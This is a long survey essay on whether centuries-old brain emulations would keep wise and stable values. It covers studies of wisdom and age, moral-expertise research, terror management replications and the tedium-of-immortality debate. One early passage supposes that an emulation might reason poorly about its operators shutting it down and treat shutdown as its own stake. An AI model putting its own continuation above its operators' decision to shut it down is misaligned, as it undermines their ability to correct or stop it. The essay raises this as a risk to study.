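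In the second experiment, some students thought about their own situation using their name and "he" or "she" instead of "I". Their reasoning was about as wise as that of students who thought about a friend. The third experiment used a story about betrayal and compared 267 people aged 20 to 40 with 202 aged 60 to 80. Both age groups reasoned less wisely about their own problems than about those of friends and relatives, and the difference was similar in size. The older group reasoned no more wisely than the younger group about either kind of problem.

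The 2010 study that found older Americans wiser used stories about strangers, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with it. Grossmann and Kross suggest that when people have details about a particular case, they ignore what they know about how such situations usually turn out. A 70-year-old may know how most affairs end and still fail to apply that knowledge to their own marriage.

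The gap is probably smaller than the first experiment suggests. *Do bystanders always see more than the players*, a meta-analysis of six studies, estimates it at 0.32 standard deviations, but six studies were too few to check whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. The scoring is also questionable because it counts willingness to compromise as wise, and someone with an unfaithful partner may have good reasons to leave instead of compromising.

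If the pattern holds for emulations, a 300-year-old emulation might give excellent advice about a dispute between strangers but reason poorly about whether its operators should shut it down. Having it write about itself in the third person could help. Asking another copy of the same person might help less, since the copy could see the shutdown as its own problem.

### How moral judgment changes

People score higher on wisdom tests for considering many sides of a question, but an emulation in a position of trust would also have to decide what is right. Showing that moral judgment improves is much harder than showing that it changes.

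The classic long study is *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), by Anne Colby, Lawrence Kohlberg and two colleagues. They followed 58 American boys, aged 10 to 16 at the start, for 20 years and interviewed them every three or four years about moral dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford that could save his dying wife. The interviewers scored participants' reasons, not whether they approved of the theft.

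Kohlberg arranged these reasons in stages. A child at the first stage might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. Someone at the third stage appeals to what a good husband would do, someone at the fourth to the need for laws that everyone obeys, and someone at the fifth to rights that laws ought to protect. Participants almost never skipped a stage as they moved up, and they moved down between interviews only about 4% of the time. They made most of their progress before their mid-twenties, and few reached the fifth stage.

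This is good evidence of orderly change in young people's reasoning. The change counts as an improvement only if we accept Kohlberg's ranking, which puts reasoning about rights and justice at the top. The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that the ranking undervalues care for particular people and that the theory rested on a study of boys. Kohlberg's team had also developed the scoring system partly from interviews with some of the same participants, which made the results more likely to fit the theory.

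Studies of later adulthood compare age groups instead of following the same people over time. McNair and colleagues (2019), in *Age differences in moral judgment*, found that older adults were less willing than younger ones to accept harming one person to save several. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, would often call the older adults' answers worse, while people who believe in strict limits on harming others would call them better.

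Researchers also disagree about how age affects the weight people give to intentions. PsyPost's *Older adults' moral judgments are influenced more by malicious intent* describes research by Alyssa Minton and colleagues in which motives mattered more to older people. But *Moral judgment in old age* (Margoni and colleagues, 2018) reports that older people gave more weight to outcomes and condemned accidental harm more harshly. Either tendency could come from experience, from brain aging or from growing up in a different period.

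### Whether ethicists judge or behave better

Professional ethicists have spent decades thinking about moral questions, so they are the closest available substitute for people who have done so for much longer. Researchers can test their judgment without deciding which moral theory is true. For example, they can check whether the order of the questions changes ethicists' verdicts, which nearly everyone agrees it shouldn't.

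In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether experience improves moral judgment by giving philosophers and other people pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. Someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, or, in the other version, stop it by pushing a man in front of it. People are more likely to judge the two actions alike if they read about the push first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and it also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

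In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who reported expertise on these issues, or who said they already had stable opinions about them, were just as susceptible. A few moments of extra thought are a weak test of whether reflection helps, but these philosophers had already had years to think about such cases.

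Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust examined behaviour in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), a survey of American academics. The results for eating meat were typical:

| | Considered regularly eating mammals morally bad | Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other fields | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists had much stricter opinions about food than professors in other fields, but the difference in what they ate was too small to be statistically reliable. They also behaved no better overall on other measures, such as voting and answering students' emails. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that specialised ethics books were missing from academic libraries about 50% more often than comparable books in other areas of philosophy, although nobody knows who took them.

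These studies can't show what the ethicists would have been like in another career. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to ethics, and studying it brings them up to average. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided this problem in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020) by assigning 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. According to campus restaurant receipts, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who studied eating meat and stayed at 52% among those who studied charity. Moral argument can therefore change what people do, at least for a while, but someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat wouldn't call this change an improvement.

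### Improvement over centuries

No study comes close to showing that moral judgment would keep improving for centuries, which matters for plans that rely on long reflection to find good values. In both Kohlberg's interviews and the Berlin test, people made most of their progress before their late twenties. The Berlin scores levelled off well below the top of the scale, with an average of only 3.2 out of 7 in the sample mentioned earlier. Most people therefore had plenty of room to improve, but apparently didn't do so over the next 35 years.

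Wisdom could still improve very slowly with age. Dong and colleagues' average correlation of 0.04 amounts to about 0.0025 standard deviations of wisdom per year, if the ages in a typical sample have a standard deviation of 17 years. That is negligible over a career, but over 300 years it would add up to about 0.75 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above roughly three-quarters of people today. However, the correlation comes from comparing different people, and there is no particular reason to expect the trend to stay linear.

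Operators could check whether experience has improved an emulation's wisdom and moral judgment by giving the same dilemmas to the old emulation and to a fresh copy of its original scan, without telling the raters which mind gave which answers. This should work well for the first century or so. After several centuries, the raters might no longer understand the older mind's reasons and could easily mistake an improvement for a decline.

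## Awareness of death as a source of values and meaning

Everyone whose values psychologists have measured could expect to die within about a century. An emulation that doesn't age, and whose operators keep backups, might not expect to die for thousands of years. Some psychologists think that people hold on to their values partly to protect themselves from the fear of death, and some philosophers think that little could matter to someone who couldn't die. If either group is right, even a healthy, well-occupied emulation could lose its values because it no longer expected to die.

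### Terror management theory

In 1986, the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory, drawing on the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They argued that people would live in terror of death if nothing kept the fear in check. One protection is a cultural worldview, a shared set of beliefs about what is good and what gives life meaning. Another is self-esteem, the sense of living up to that worldview's standards. Someone who contributes to a nation or a religion can feel that part of them will survive.

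If a worldview protects people from the fear of death, reminding them of death should make them defend it more strongly. Psychologists call this prediction the mortality salience hypothesis, and most experiments test it in a similar way.

Half of the participants write briefly about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them as they die. The others answer the same questions about something else, such as toothache or watching television. Everyone then spends a few minutes on an unrelated task, often a mood questionnaire. According to the theory, people at first push thoughts of death out of their minds, and only start defending their worldview once they are no longer consciously thinking about death.

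Finally, the participants read two short essays, supposedly by immigrants, one praising the United States and one criticising it. They rate each essay and its author, which gives a score for patriotism:

patriotism = average rating of the pro-American essay − average rating of the anti-American essay

Someone who gives the first essay a 6 and the second a 3 has a score of 3, the difference between the two ratings. If the theory is right, Americans who wrote about death should score higher on average than those who wrote about toothache.

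### Many Labs 4 and the dispute over exclusions

The early evidence looked very strong. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes a 2010 analysis in which Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher combined 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between being reminded of death and the predicted response. That equals a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations, so the average person reminded of death would respond more strongly than 77% of the comparison group.

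In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories tested more than 2,200 participants in a replication of a 1994 experiment. The aim was to find out whether advice from the original researchers helps a replication succeed. About half of the laboratories were randomly assigned to follow a procedure developed with those researchers, and the rest designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect, so the project provided little evidence on the value of advice. The final report, in 2022, gave an overall difference of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

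Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that the team had departed from its own plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people per condition at each laboratory. They found a significant effect when they kept only the laboratories that met this standard.

Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data using both teams' choices. The table gives the estimated effect in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets. Chatard's selection includes only laboratories that followed the expert advice, while Klein's also includes those that designed their own procedure.

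| Participants counted in the expert-advised laboratories | Klein's selection | Chatard's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16), 1,544 people | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28), 699 people |
| White and born in the US | 0.04 (−0.11 to 0.19), 1,223 people | 0.14 (−0.11 to 0.39), 378 people |
| Also identified strongly with the US | 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.21), 1,070 people | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49), 225 people |

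A reasonable argument for the narrower groups is that people can only defend a patriotic worldview if they hold one. But the narrowest selection excludes about 90% of the participants, and its interval is too wide to show whether there is an effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues tried 45 combinations of exclusion rules, of which 43 gave evidence against the effect and two gave very weak evidence for it. With nearly everyone included, the data were about ten times more likely if there was no effect than if every laboratory had the same positive effect.

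The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election as president. This unusual political period might have changed how Americans reacted to essays about their country, and one of the original researchers had said they wouldn't run the study then.

But later tests at other times also failed. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tested 784 Americans online in July 2019. Average patriotism was 1.15 among those who wrote about death and 1.17 among those who wrote about toothache, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. They also expected thoughts of death to make people more generous with an imaginary lottery prize, as a way of being remembered, but those who wrote about death gave slightly less to friends and charities.

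Treger and colleagues pooled five of their own studies and found an average effect close to zero. Most participants were online and older than the students in earlier experiments, which could have weakened the effect. But most people in the fifth study were undergraduates who came to a laboratory, and the effect didn't appear there either. In *Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues, 2019), 128 volunteers read an essay about how humans differ from animals, and a reminder of death didn't make them like it more.

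### How hundreds of successes could mislead

Small samples and selective publication can explain much of why hundreds of published experiments found an effect that large replications did not. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), by Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, reviews between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. It concludes that some of the effects are real, but that most of the studies were too small and many of the findings may be spurious. It advises anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18, or about 0.37 standard deviations.

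The typical study had about 28 people in each condition. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.54 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.37, only about 27% of such studies will get a significant result, and chance will have exaggerated the effect in all of them. If journals published only the significant results, the average published effect would be about 0.70, close to what Burke's team found. Even with no true effect, the average published result in the predicted direction would be about 0.64, so the size of the published effects is almost no guide to the size of the real one.

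The number of successes is more informative. With no true effect, about 1 study in 40 would reach significance in the predicted direction, so researchers would have had to run about 11,000 experiments to get 277 successes. With a true effect of 0.37, they would have needed about 1,000. But they could have produced many more false successes by trying several measures or ways of excluding participants and reporting the one that gave a significant result.

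Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) draws a much harsher conclusion than the review does from the same data. It estimates that the average experiment, counting unpublished ones, had about an 11% chance of reaching statistical significance, and it can't rule out the 5% expected if no effect existed. It makes an exception for 15 studies whose results are too strong to be luck, though errors or fraud could have produced some of them.

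*Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) tested a more specific version of the theory, in which reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. Burke, who led the 2010 analysis, was one of the researchers. They found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, but different corrections for selective reporting gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15.

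The writing task does make people think about death. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested more than 3,400 students at 22 laboratories. Some made words out of a set of letters, while others filled in incomplete words such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Six of the 25 incomplete words could be about death, and people who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more of them that way than people who had written about dental pain. Thoughts of death were also more accessible immediately after the writing task than after a delay, the opposite of what the theory's account of suppression implies. The researchers collected the data in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many participants may already have been thinking about death.

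A few minutes of writing about death therefore probably has little or no effect on most people's patriotism. This doesn't refute Becker's broader idea that fear of death helped to shape religions and nations, because the experiments test only a brief reminder. A large effect wouldn't have shown that people need death in order to have values either, because the people who wrote about toothache were also going to die and had ordinary values.

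### Lives that don't age and lives that can't end

The philosophical claims are about people who have no death to expect, and no experiment can create that condition. Anderson (2014), in *Death and Value Reignition*, complains that philosophers use "immortal" for two very different kinds of life, one that lasts much longer than usual and one that can't end. Even most gods of mythology are immortal only in the weaker sense, since Osiris and Adonis both die. Anderson would call anyone who can die mortal, however unlikely their death is.

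By that definition, every emulation is mortal, because it runs on physical machines that someone could destroy. Backups reduce the risk but can't remove it. Suppose an emulation has three copies in different places, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction every year, and the operators replace any they lose. The chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. But a bankruptcy, a war or a court order could eliminate every copy at once, and if the yearly chance of that is 0.1%, more backups of the same kind won't lower it. The emulation would survive 1,000 outside years on average, and its chance of lasting 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000.

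If it ran at 1,000 times human speed, those 1,000 years would contain a million subjective ones. Death would be certain in the long run but too remote to affect most decisions. Restoring a backup would also lose everything since the last save. With monthly backups, that could be up to 83 subjective years, and the person who had lived them might regard the loss as a kind of death.

### Whether choices need scarce time

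Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) makes the best-known recent case that human values depend on death. He argues that valuing something partly means giving it priority over other things, and people need priorities because they don't have time for everything. Someone with endless time could do everything eventually, so they would have much less reason to put anything first. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl similarly warned that immortals could put off every action forever.

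This is convincing for things that can wait. If learning the cello takes ten years, it uses a quarter of the time of someone with 40 years left, but only about 3% of the time of someone with 300. Someone with endless time would only be delaying other things, so their choosing the cello over the violin would be weak evidence of what they cared about.

Scheffler's critics, including John Martin Fischer and Niko Kolodny, reply that opportunities, relationships and projects can end even if the person's life doesn't. Many of the most important choices therefore can't wait. A parent who misses a daughter's first day of school can't make up for it with another thousand years, and a friend in trouble needs help now. As long as other people and the world keep changing, somebody with endless time still has to decide what to put first.

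Emulations could avoid some of these choices by making copies. One copy could go to the school while another helped the friend. This would be good for the daughter and the friend, but each copy would still miss one of the two events.

Children also seem to be a counterexample to Scheffler's view, since they love their parents and care about fairness before they understand that they will die. Scheffler could answer that they learn what to care about from adults whose lives death has shaped. That answer would be reassuring about emulations, because an emulation of an adult would begin with values formed in the same way. It would lack those values only if it later lost them, and the argument about scarcity includes no estimate of how long that would take.

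### Courage and mortal danger

Martha Nussbaum argued in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) that some virtues need the risk of death. The Greek gods can't be courageous the way a soldier can, because they can't be killed. Their friendships also lack the possibility of dying for a friend. If we value courage and sacrifice, we have a reason to be glad we are mortal.

Fischer replied that immortals would still need courage, because they could risk terrible pain, disgrace or the loss of everyone they loved. Nussbaum later accepted that her argument had claimed too much, and in 2013 she criticised it as a false consolation. Anderson still thinks that a person whom nothing could injure would lose a large part of ethical life, but that wouldn't apply to an immortal who could still suffer or lose a friend.

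The importance of bodily danger to an emulation would depend on its backups. A firefighter who would be restored from that morning's backup would risk losing only one day, so entering a burning building would take less courage than it does now. Other dangers would grow, because someone who captured an emulation could make it suffer for thousands of subjective years. Opposing a cruel operator might therefore take more courage than any human has ever needed.

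### A life with stages

Scheffler also argues that people understand a life as a series of stages, such as childhood, middle age and old age, each with its own tasks. They judge what is worth doing partly by the stage they are in. He adds that ideas such as danger, illness and safety get much of their meaning from the fact that people can die. We therefore can't assume that a being whose life had no stages or end would value things as we do.

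An ageless emulation would lose some of these stages. If it stayed biologically 45, it might never feel it was time to hand over its work to younger people, and it would have less reason to care about what it left behind. But many stages don't depend on aging. A person can be a beginner, then an expert, then a teacher, and repeat the sequence in a new field. Parenthood also changes as the child grows up, even if the parent doesn't age.

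Scheffler's argument is therefore better evidence that a person's values would change than that they would stop valuing things. The change could still be large. Someone who never expected to grow old might see no point in retirement, inheritance or making way for the next generation, and a society run by such people could be very hard on newcomers.

### What an emulation might lose

If terror management theory were right, an emulation that felt safe might become less attached to its culture, and one whose operators often mentioned deletion might become more hostile to outsiders. The replications give little reason to expect either. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to assume an effect of 0.37 standard deviations, but even that would be a response measured within minutes, not a lasting change in values.

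The philosophical arguments suggest a more limited change. An emulation would probably feel less urgency about anything it could do later, and it would lose some reasons for courage and for planning a legacy. Its love for particular people and concern about injustice could continue, because people would still need help at particular times and could still be harmed.

Anderson proposes that death is also useful because the sense that time is running out can revive the desires that give people a reason to go on living. This would help a mortal person recover from the boredom that Bernard Williams thought would ruin a very long life. It would do little for an emulation that expected to last a million subjective years. In the surveys of time horizons, people who felt they had less time left were also, if anything, less happy. A project deadline might create the same urgency without threatening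 anyone's life.

The operators could do more harm by making every loss reversible. If they restored an emulation's virtual world whenever a project failed or a friendship ended, the emulation's choices would no longer have lasting consequences. The arguments about scarcity and risk would then apply to it almost as strongly as to someone who couldn't die.

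## The argument that an endless life must become tedious

The philosopher Bernard Williams began the modern debate about whether an endless life must become tedious with his 1973 essay *The Makropulos case*. An emulation that stopped expecting to die might feel less urgency and still care about its friends and its work, but his argument implies that, given enough time, it would stop caring about them.

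Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. A sixteenth-century court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. By the time of the play she is a celebrated singer. Williams gives her age as 342, with 300 of those years spent at the physical age of 42, though the philosopher Connie Rosati later calculated from the text that she is 337. Nothing gives her joy any more, and singing and silence seem the same to her. She refuses a second dose, which would have given her another 300 years, and dies.

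An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through Elina's extra 300 years in less than four months.

### From categorical desires to tedium

Williams began with people's reasons for living. Someone who expects to be alive next winter may want a warm coat, but wanting the coat gives them no reason to survive until then. Williams called desires like this conditional, because they assume that the person will be alive. A categorical desire gives the person a reason to go on living. Wanting to raise a child or finish a novel could be a desire of this kind. Most people have several, so they can lose one and still have a reason to live.

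Williams never set out his argument in numbered steps, and philosophers disagree about what he meant. Gorman (2016), in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, reconstructs it in a way that avoids some common objections. In a shortened form, the argument is:

1. A person has a reason to go on living only while they have categorical desires to pursue.
2. Pursuing a categorical desire exhausts it in a finite time.
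3. A person's character lets them take up only a finite number of categorical desires.
4. Therefore, anyone who lives long enough will use up all the categorical desires open to them.
5. A person with no categorical desires left will be permanently and intolerably bored.
6. Therefore, anyone who lives forever will eventually have no reason to live.

The third step matters most. Even if the world offers endless things to do, people can take a real interest only in those that connect with what they already care about.

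Williams argued that Elina could not escape boredom by changing her character. He set two conditions on any future worth wanting: the person living it must be me, and it must serve desires I have now. Elina will eventually exhaust what life can offer someone with her character, and if she changes enough to find life fresh again, the person who benefits will no longer be her.

Aaron Smuts objected that people replace their interests throughout an ordinary life and remain themselves. Gorman thinks Williams could accept this, as long as each new interest grows out of earlier ones. Interests adopted only to cure boredom wouldn't count. A traveller takes an interest in finding their seat on a plane because they want to reach London, but finding it doesn't give them a reason to live. Gorman thinks someone who takes up oil painting only because they need a reason to live has no better motive than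 the traveller.

Interests can begin more casually than this argument assumes, because someone's reason for first trying an activity doesn't determine what it will come to mean to them. A lonely person may join a choir just to meet people and find, two years later, that they love singing.

Mitchell-Yellin (2021) finds a deeper problem in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*. Williams seems to have thought that people remain the same over time partly because they keep some of their categorical desires. If Elina had lost all of hers, she would no longer exist to be bored. If she still had them but they no longer moved her, Williams would need something besides desire to explain why. This problem arises even if we leave open how much a person can change and still be the same person.

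### Feeling bored and having nothing left

Elina's trouble has to be worse than ordinary boredom, which passes. Gorman separates four cases:

| | Bored with one thing | Bored with everything |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Someone tires of a television series after four episodes, then enjoys it again later | Nothing appeals for an afternoon or a few days |
| Permanent | A coin collector has got everything they ever will out of coins | Nothing will ever hold the person's interest again, and they know it |

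Only the last case, permanent boredom with everything, would make a life as bad as Williams feared. Philosophers describe it in three ways. Jeremy Wisnewski takes Williams's "boredom" to mean simply having no categorical desires. Gorman replies with a version of Sleeping Beauty who has formed no categorical desires and never wakes up. She lacks a reason to live, in Williams's sense, but it would be odd to call her bored. Gorman therefore treats the boredom as an accurate emotional reaction to running out of categorical desires. Mitchell-Yellin is concerned with a loss of meaning, in which a person no longer sees any reason to continue.

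In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from living a boring life. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone responsible for an emulation. Advanced technology could remove the feeling, so an emulation might happily watch the same clip of indoor tennis for a century, but its life would still be monotonous. If boredom is an accurate response to having nothing left to live for, operators who removed the feeling would leave its cause in place.

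"Tedium" here means a lasting condition in which a person has nothing left that they could come to care about, whether or not that condition feels unpleasant.

### How much boredom is too much

Williams wrote that an eternal life would need something that made boredom "unthinkable". John Martin Fischer objected in 1994 that this requirement is a double standard, because nobody expects an ordinary life to be free of boredom. Hunter Steele had made a similar point in 1976, arguing that a reasonably happy man would gladly accept an endless life in which he was bored for the same proportion of the time as he is now.

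Burley (2008), in *Immortality and boredom*, answers that proportions make no sense in an infinite life, which could contain a spell of boredom of any length and still have room for more. This is only partly right, because some proportions can be defined over the long run. If someone is bored every Sunday forever, the share of bored days settles at one in seven. But a low share is less reassuring than Steele supposed, since a single million-year spell of boredom would have a long-run share of zero.

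The puzzle disappears in a life of 300 years. A tenth of that life is 30 years, which most people would accept if it were spread over scattered afternoons but might not if it came all at once.

Gorman's reading also removes the double standard, because permanent boredom would ruin a short life as well as a long one. On this reading, Williams claims that everyone would eventually become permanently bored, so his critics have to show that some people never would.

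### Pleasures that don't wear out

Fischer's best-known reply distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can may have no wish to do it again. But people who have enjoyed good food, music, sex and meditation many times still want more. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) quotes the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for 62 years.

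Gorman replies that boredom is a response to a lack of interest, and pleasure doesn't guarantee interest. Thirst makes water enjoyable again every day, but the desire to quench it is a conditional desire, so Lamont's example shows that enjoyment can last, but not that it gives anyone a reason to live.

Music and friendship are better examples. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point out that it would be strange to say one had already got everything out of friendship. People don't value a friend mainly as a source of new information, so they need not lose interest when the friend stops surprising them.

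Fischer later made the bolder claim, in *Life Is Good* (The Philosophers' Magazine), that a life with no projects left could still be worth choosing. A bored passenger on a long flight may do the crossword and look forward to mediocre meals, but doesn't wish for the plane to explode. A dog has no projects in Williams's sense, yet an early death still deprives it of good experiences. If Fischer is right, the first step of the argument is false, because pleasant experiences give a person some reason to continue living after their categorical desires have gone.

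Burley doubts that anyone, on reflection, would consider one pleasant sensation after another a desirable human life. He mentions Christine Overall's suggestion that an immortal dog could be happy forever looking forward to breakfast and a walk. The disagreement is about what makes a life good, so no experiment could settle it. But an emulation that became content in this way would no longer pursue what it once cared about, which could matter a great deal to people relying on its values.

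Fischer also borrows an argument from Thomas Nagel. Suppose that every Monday you could choose between another healthy week and a painless death. Nagel would choose the week. Fischer says that he would too, every time, and he considers this equivalent to choosing to live forever. The choices aren't equivalent, because someone who decides every Monday can always change their mind. To be confident that he would still choose the week on his 50,000th Monday, almost a thousand years from now, Fischer also has to assume that his life wouldn't have become tedious by then, which Williams denied.

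### A library that keeps growing

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams and his supporters picture life as a library with a large but fixed number of books. A reader with endless time would finish them all. But people keep writing novels, and new diseases keep appearing for doctors to cure. Even if physicists discovered every fundamental law, people would still have to apply those laws to practical problems.

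Shelly Kagan, who sides with Williams, accepts that there would always be new paintings and unsolved mathematical problems, but he thinks they would eventually stop being new in a way that could engage anyone. Gorman similarly argues that each person has a personal library, limited to the pursuits they could come to care about. Few trumpeters, for example, would find a new reason to live in a trumpet with a slightly longer bell, even though it is a new instrument.

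How long a personal library lasts depends on how quickly it grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person starts with ten pursuits they could care about, that each takes 25 years to exhaust, and that a new one appears every G years. If G is more than 25, then:

years until the person runs out = (10 × 25) ÷ (1 − 25/G)

| How often a suitable new pursuit appears | When the person runs out |
|---|---|
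| Never | after 250 years |
| Every 100 years | after about 330 years |
| Every 50 years | after about 500 years |
| Every 30 years | after about 1,500 years |
| Every 25 years or sooner | never |

Running out of pursuits would not necessarily bring permanent tedium. If a new one appeared every 50 years and held the person's interest for 25, they would still be absorbed half the time.

Williams's argument requires that a person's character limit them to a finite number of interests. An eternal life would then exhaust them, however many there were. Nobody has shown that such a limit exists, and the claim is hard to test because one interest can lead to another. Someone who learns German may come to care about Bach's cantatas, and then about organ building, neither of which would have appealed to them before.

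Later discoveries in an endless life might also be less exciting than early ones. Bostrom points out that a baby discovers that there is a world, that it contains lasting objects, and that other people live in it. Nothing an adult learns is as momentous. Yet adults can find life absorbing for decades after these discoveries, so a decline in novelty need not lead to tedium.

A fast emulation that relied on outsiders for new pursuits would wait thousands of subjective years for each one, but it could ask its operators to pause it. After a pause of 50 outside years, it would wake to the books and inventions of that period without having lived through the wait.

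### Desires that return and desires that never end

Wisnewski replies instead that a person could exhaust every categorical desire and later recover some of them. He imagines an immortal who wants to become the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. After almost a million years of practice, the immortal succeeds and sinks into boredom. A few hundred years later, someone invents a new instrument, and the immortal's old desire revives.

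Burley thinks this ambition would bring little satisfaction. Gulliver has no reason to be proud of beating the tiny Lilliputians in a race by walking briskly, and an immortal has nearly as great an advantage when outplaying people who have had only decades to practise. This objection works against Wisnewski's example, but it applies only to people who want to beat others. A musician may want to play well without caring who plays better. In a society of emulations, a competitive musician's rivals might also have had centuries to practise.

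Wisnewski's other example is a desire to experience every possible bodily pleasure, which new technology keeps reviving. Burley objects that Williams would expect an immortal to tire of such pleasures, so Wisnewski assumes what he needs to prove. Burley adds that both of Wisnewski's immortals seem more compulsive than happy.

Gorman prefers desires that never run out. A painter who wants to paint their best picture yet can succeed and then want the same thing again. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will find different people in need of different things. Both desires stay the same while the activities that satisfy them keep changing. The painter might eventually reach the limits of their ability, but the second person can continue as long as other people need help.

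Mitchell-Yellin goes further and argues that philosophers should stop concentrating on desires. Once someone gets a watch they wanted, it no longer makes sense for them to want to get it. But they still have reason to value it, for example by looking after it and minding if it gets scratched. In the same way, a woman married for 60 years hasn't finished valuing her husband. If values give people most of their reasons to live, repeatedly getting what they want is much less of a threat than Williams supposed.

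A possible objection comes from Cheshire Calhoun, who argued in 2018 that people can use up their capacity to engage with something they still consider valuable. Mitchell-Yellin answers that many people care about the same things all their lives, and that someone may be too tired or busy to show how much they care. Such lifelong caring is good evidence against any general rule that caring wears out, but it comes from lives of less than a century.

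### Forgetting and starting again

Donald Bruckner combined three replies in *Against the Tedium of Immortality* (2012). People forget what they have done, so old pursuits can become new again. Desires often return after a long enough break, even if the person remembers satisfying them. And people keep inventing new things to do. Research on boredom gives some support to the first two replies, since an activity should become interesting again when the person has something to relearn.

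Gorman agrees that someone might happily take up the piano again after a thousand years. But people may remember exactly the features that made an activity interesting, in which case forgetting the rest would not help much. Some people would also find it futile to repeat a project that had once bored them. Even losing all memory of the project might not remove this sense of futility, because an intelligent immortal would realise they had probably done it before.

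This sense of futility depends on the activity. A scientist who learned that they had made the same discovery 600 years earlier might well feel foolish. But a gardener plants beans every spring knowing they have done it before, and a parent does not find a second child pointless because of the first. Forgetting is most useful for puzzles and stories, while people can enjoy much of everyday life without it. How much someone would forget over several centuries is uncertain.

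### Too much change

Williams noticed another danger besides repetition. He remarked briefly that if Elina kept her character through endlessly varied experiences, she could remain the same only by withdrawing from them. Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, builds a separate argument on this remark, using the familiar example of an old person who sees local shops closing, printed books disappearing and young people misusing words, and thinks everything is getting worse.

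Behrendt distinguishes the resulting alienation from boredom, though both may leave a person unable to look forward to anything. A bored person withdraws because they have used up their categorical desires, while an alienated person still has such desires and withdraws to protect those desires from a world that no longer suits them.

Mitchell-Yellin also thinks a changing world is a greater threat than repetition. He argues that nobody can go on valuing something that no longer exists, because they can no longer care for it or protect it, although it makes sense to want something that doesn't exist yet. A person who lived for centuries would lose relationships, landscapes and perhaps a whole profession. They could cherish their memories of these things, but that is different from valuing the things themselves.

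The speed at which an emulation runs affects this danger. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation could live for 300 years in about four calendar months. Its friends in its home town would still be alive, but far too slow to talk to, and the virtual society around it could have changed beyond recognition. An emulation that lived for 300 years at ordinary human speed would outlive everyone it knew who had not also become an emulation.

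The remedies for boredom and alienation are nearly opposite. A bored emulation needs something new, while an alienated one may need its operators to preserve an old friendship, a language or a way of working. Operators who saw only that an alienated emulation had become cold and withdrawn might make matters worse by offering it more novelty.

### Betting on being an exception

Perhaps the simplest objection to Williams is Rosati's, that people differ in how easily they get bored. Some seem to find almost everything interesting, and others are content with very little. Larry Temkin reports that the philosopher Frances Kamm never tires of art museums and Derek Parfit never tired of hearing *The Marriage of Figaro*. If boredom depends on temperament and circumstances, having a human character is not enough to guarantee it.

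Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa reach a similar conclusion in *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009). They draw on psychological studies to distinguish situational boredom, a reaction to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, which is pervasive and lasting. Repeating an activity can cause situational boredom, but that is not evidence that it must eventually cause habitual boredom. A supporter of Williams could answer that nobody in these studies has lived long enough to run out of interests.

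Gorman accepts that some people might enjoy living forever, but argues that nobody has good reason to expect to be one of them. Parfit's love of Mozart had lasted only decades, and the only way to find out whether an interest is inexhaustible is to pursue it for far longer than anyone has lived. In *Immortality and Meaning* (2009), Burley is even more cautious, proposing that neither side has firm grounds for its claims.

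This weaker argument could be right even if tedium is not inevitable. Gorman compares the possible results of taking an elixir that makes a person truly immortal:

| | If the person would become permanently bored | If the person would stay interested |
|---|---|---|
| Take the elixir | −∞ | +∞ |
| Refuse it | 100 | 100 |

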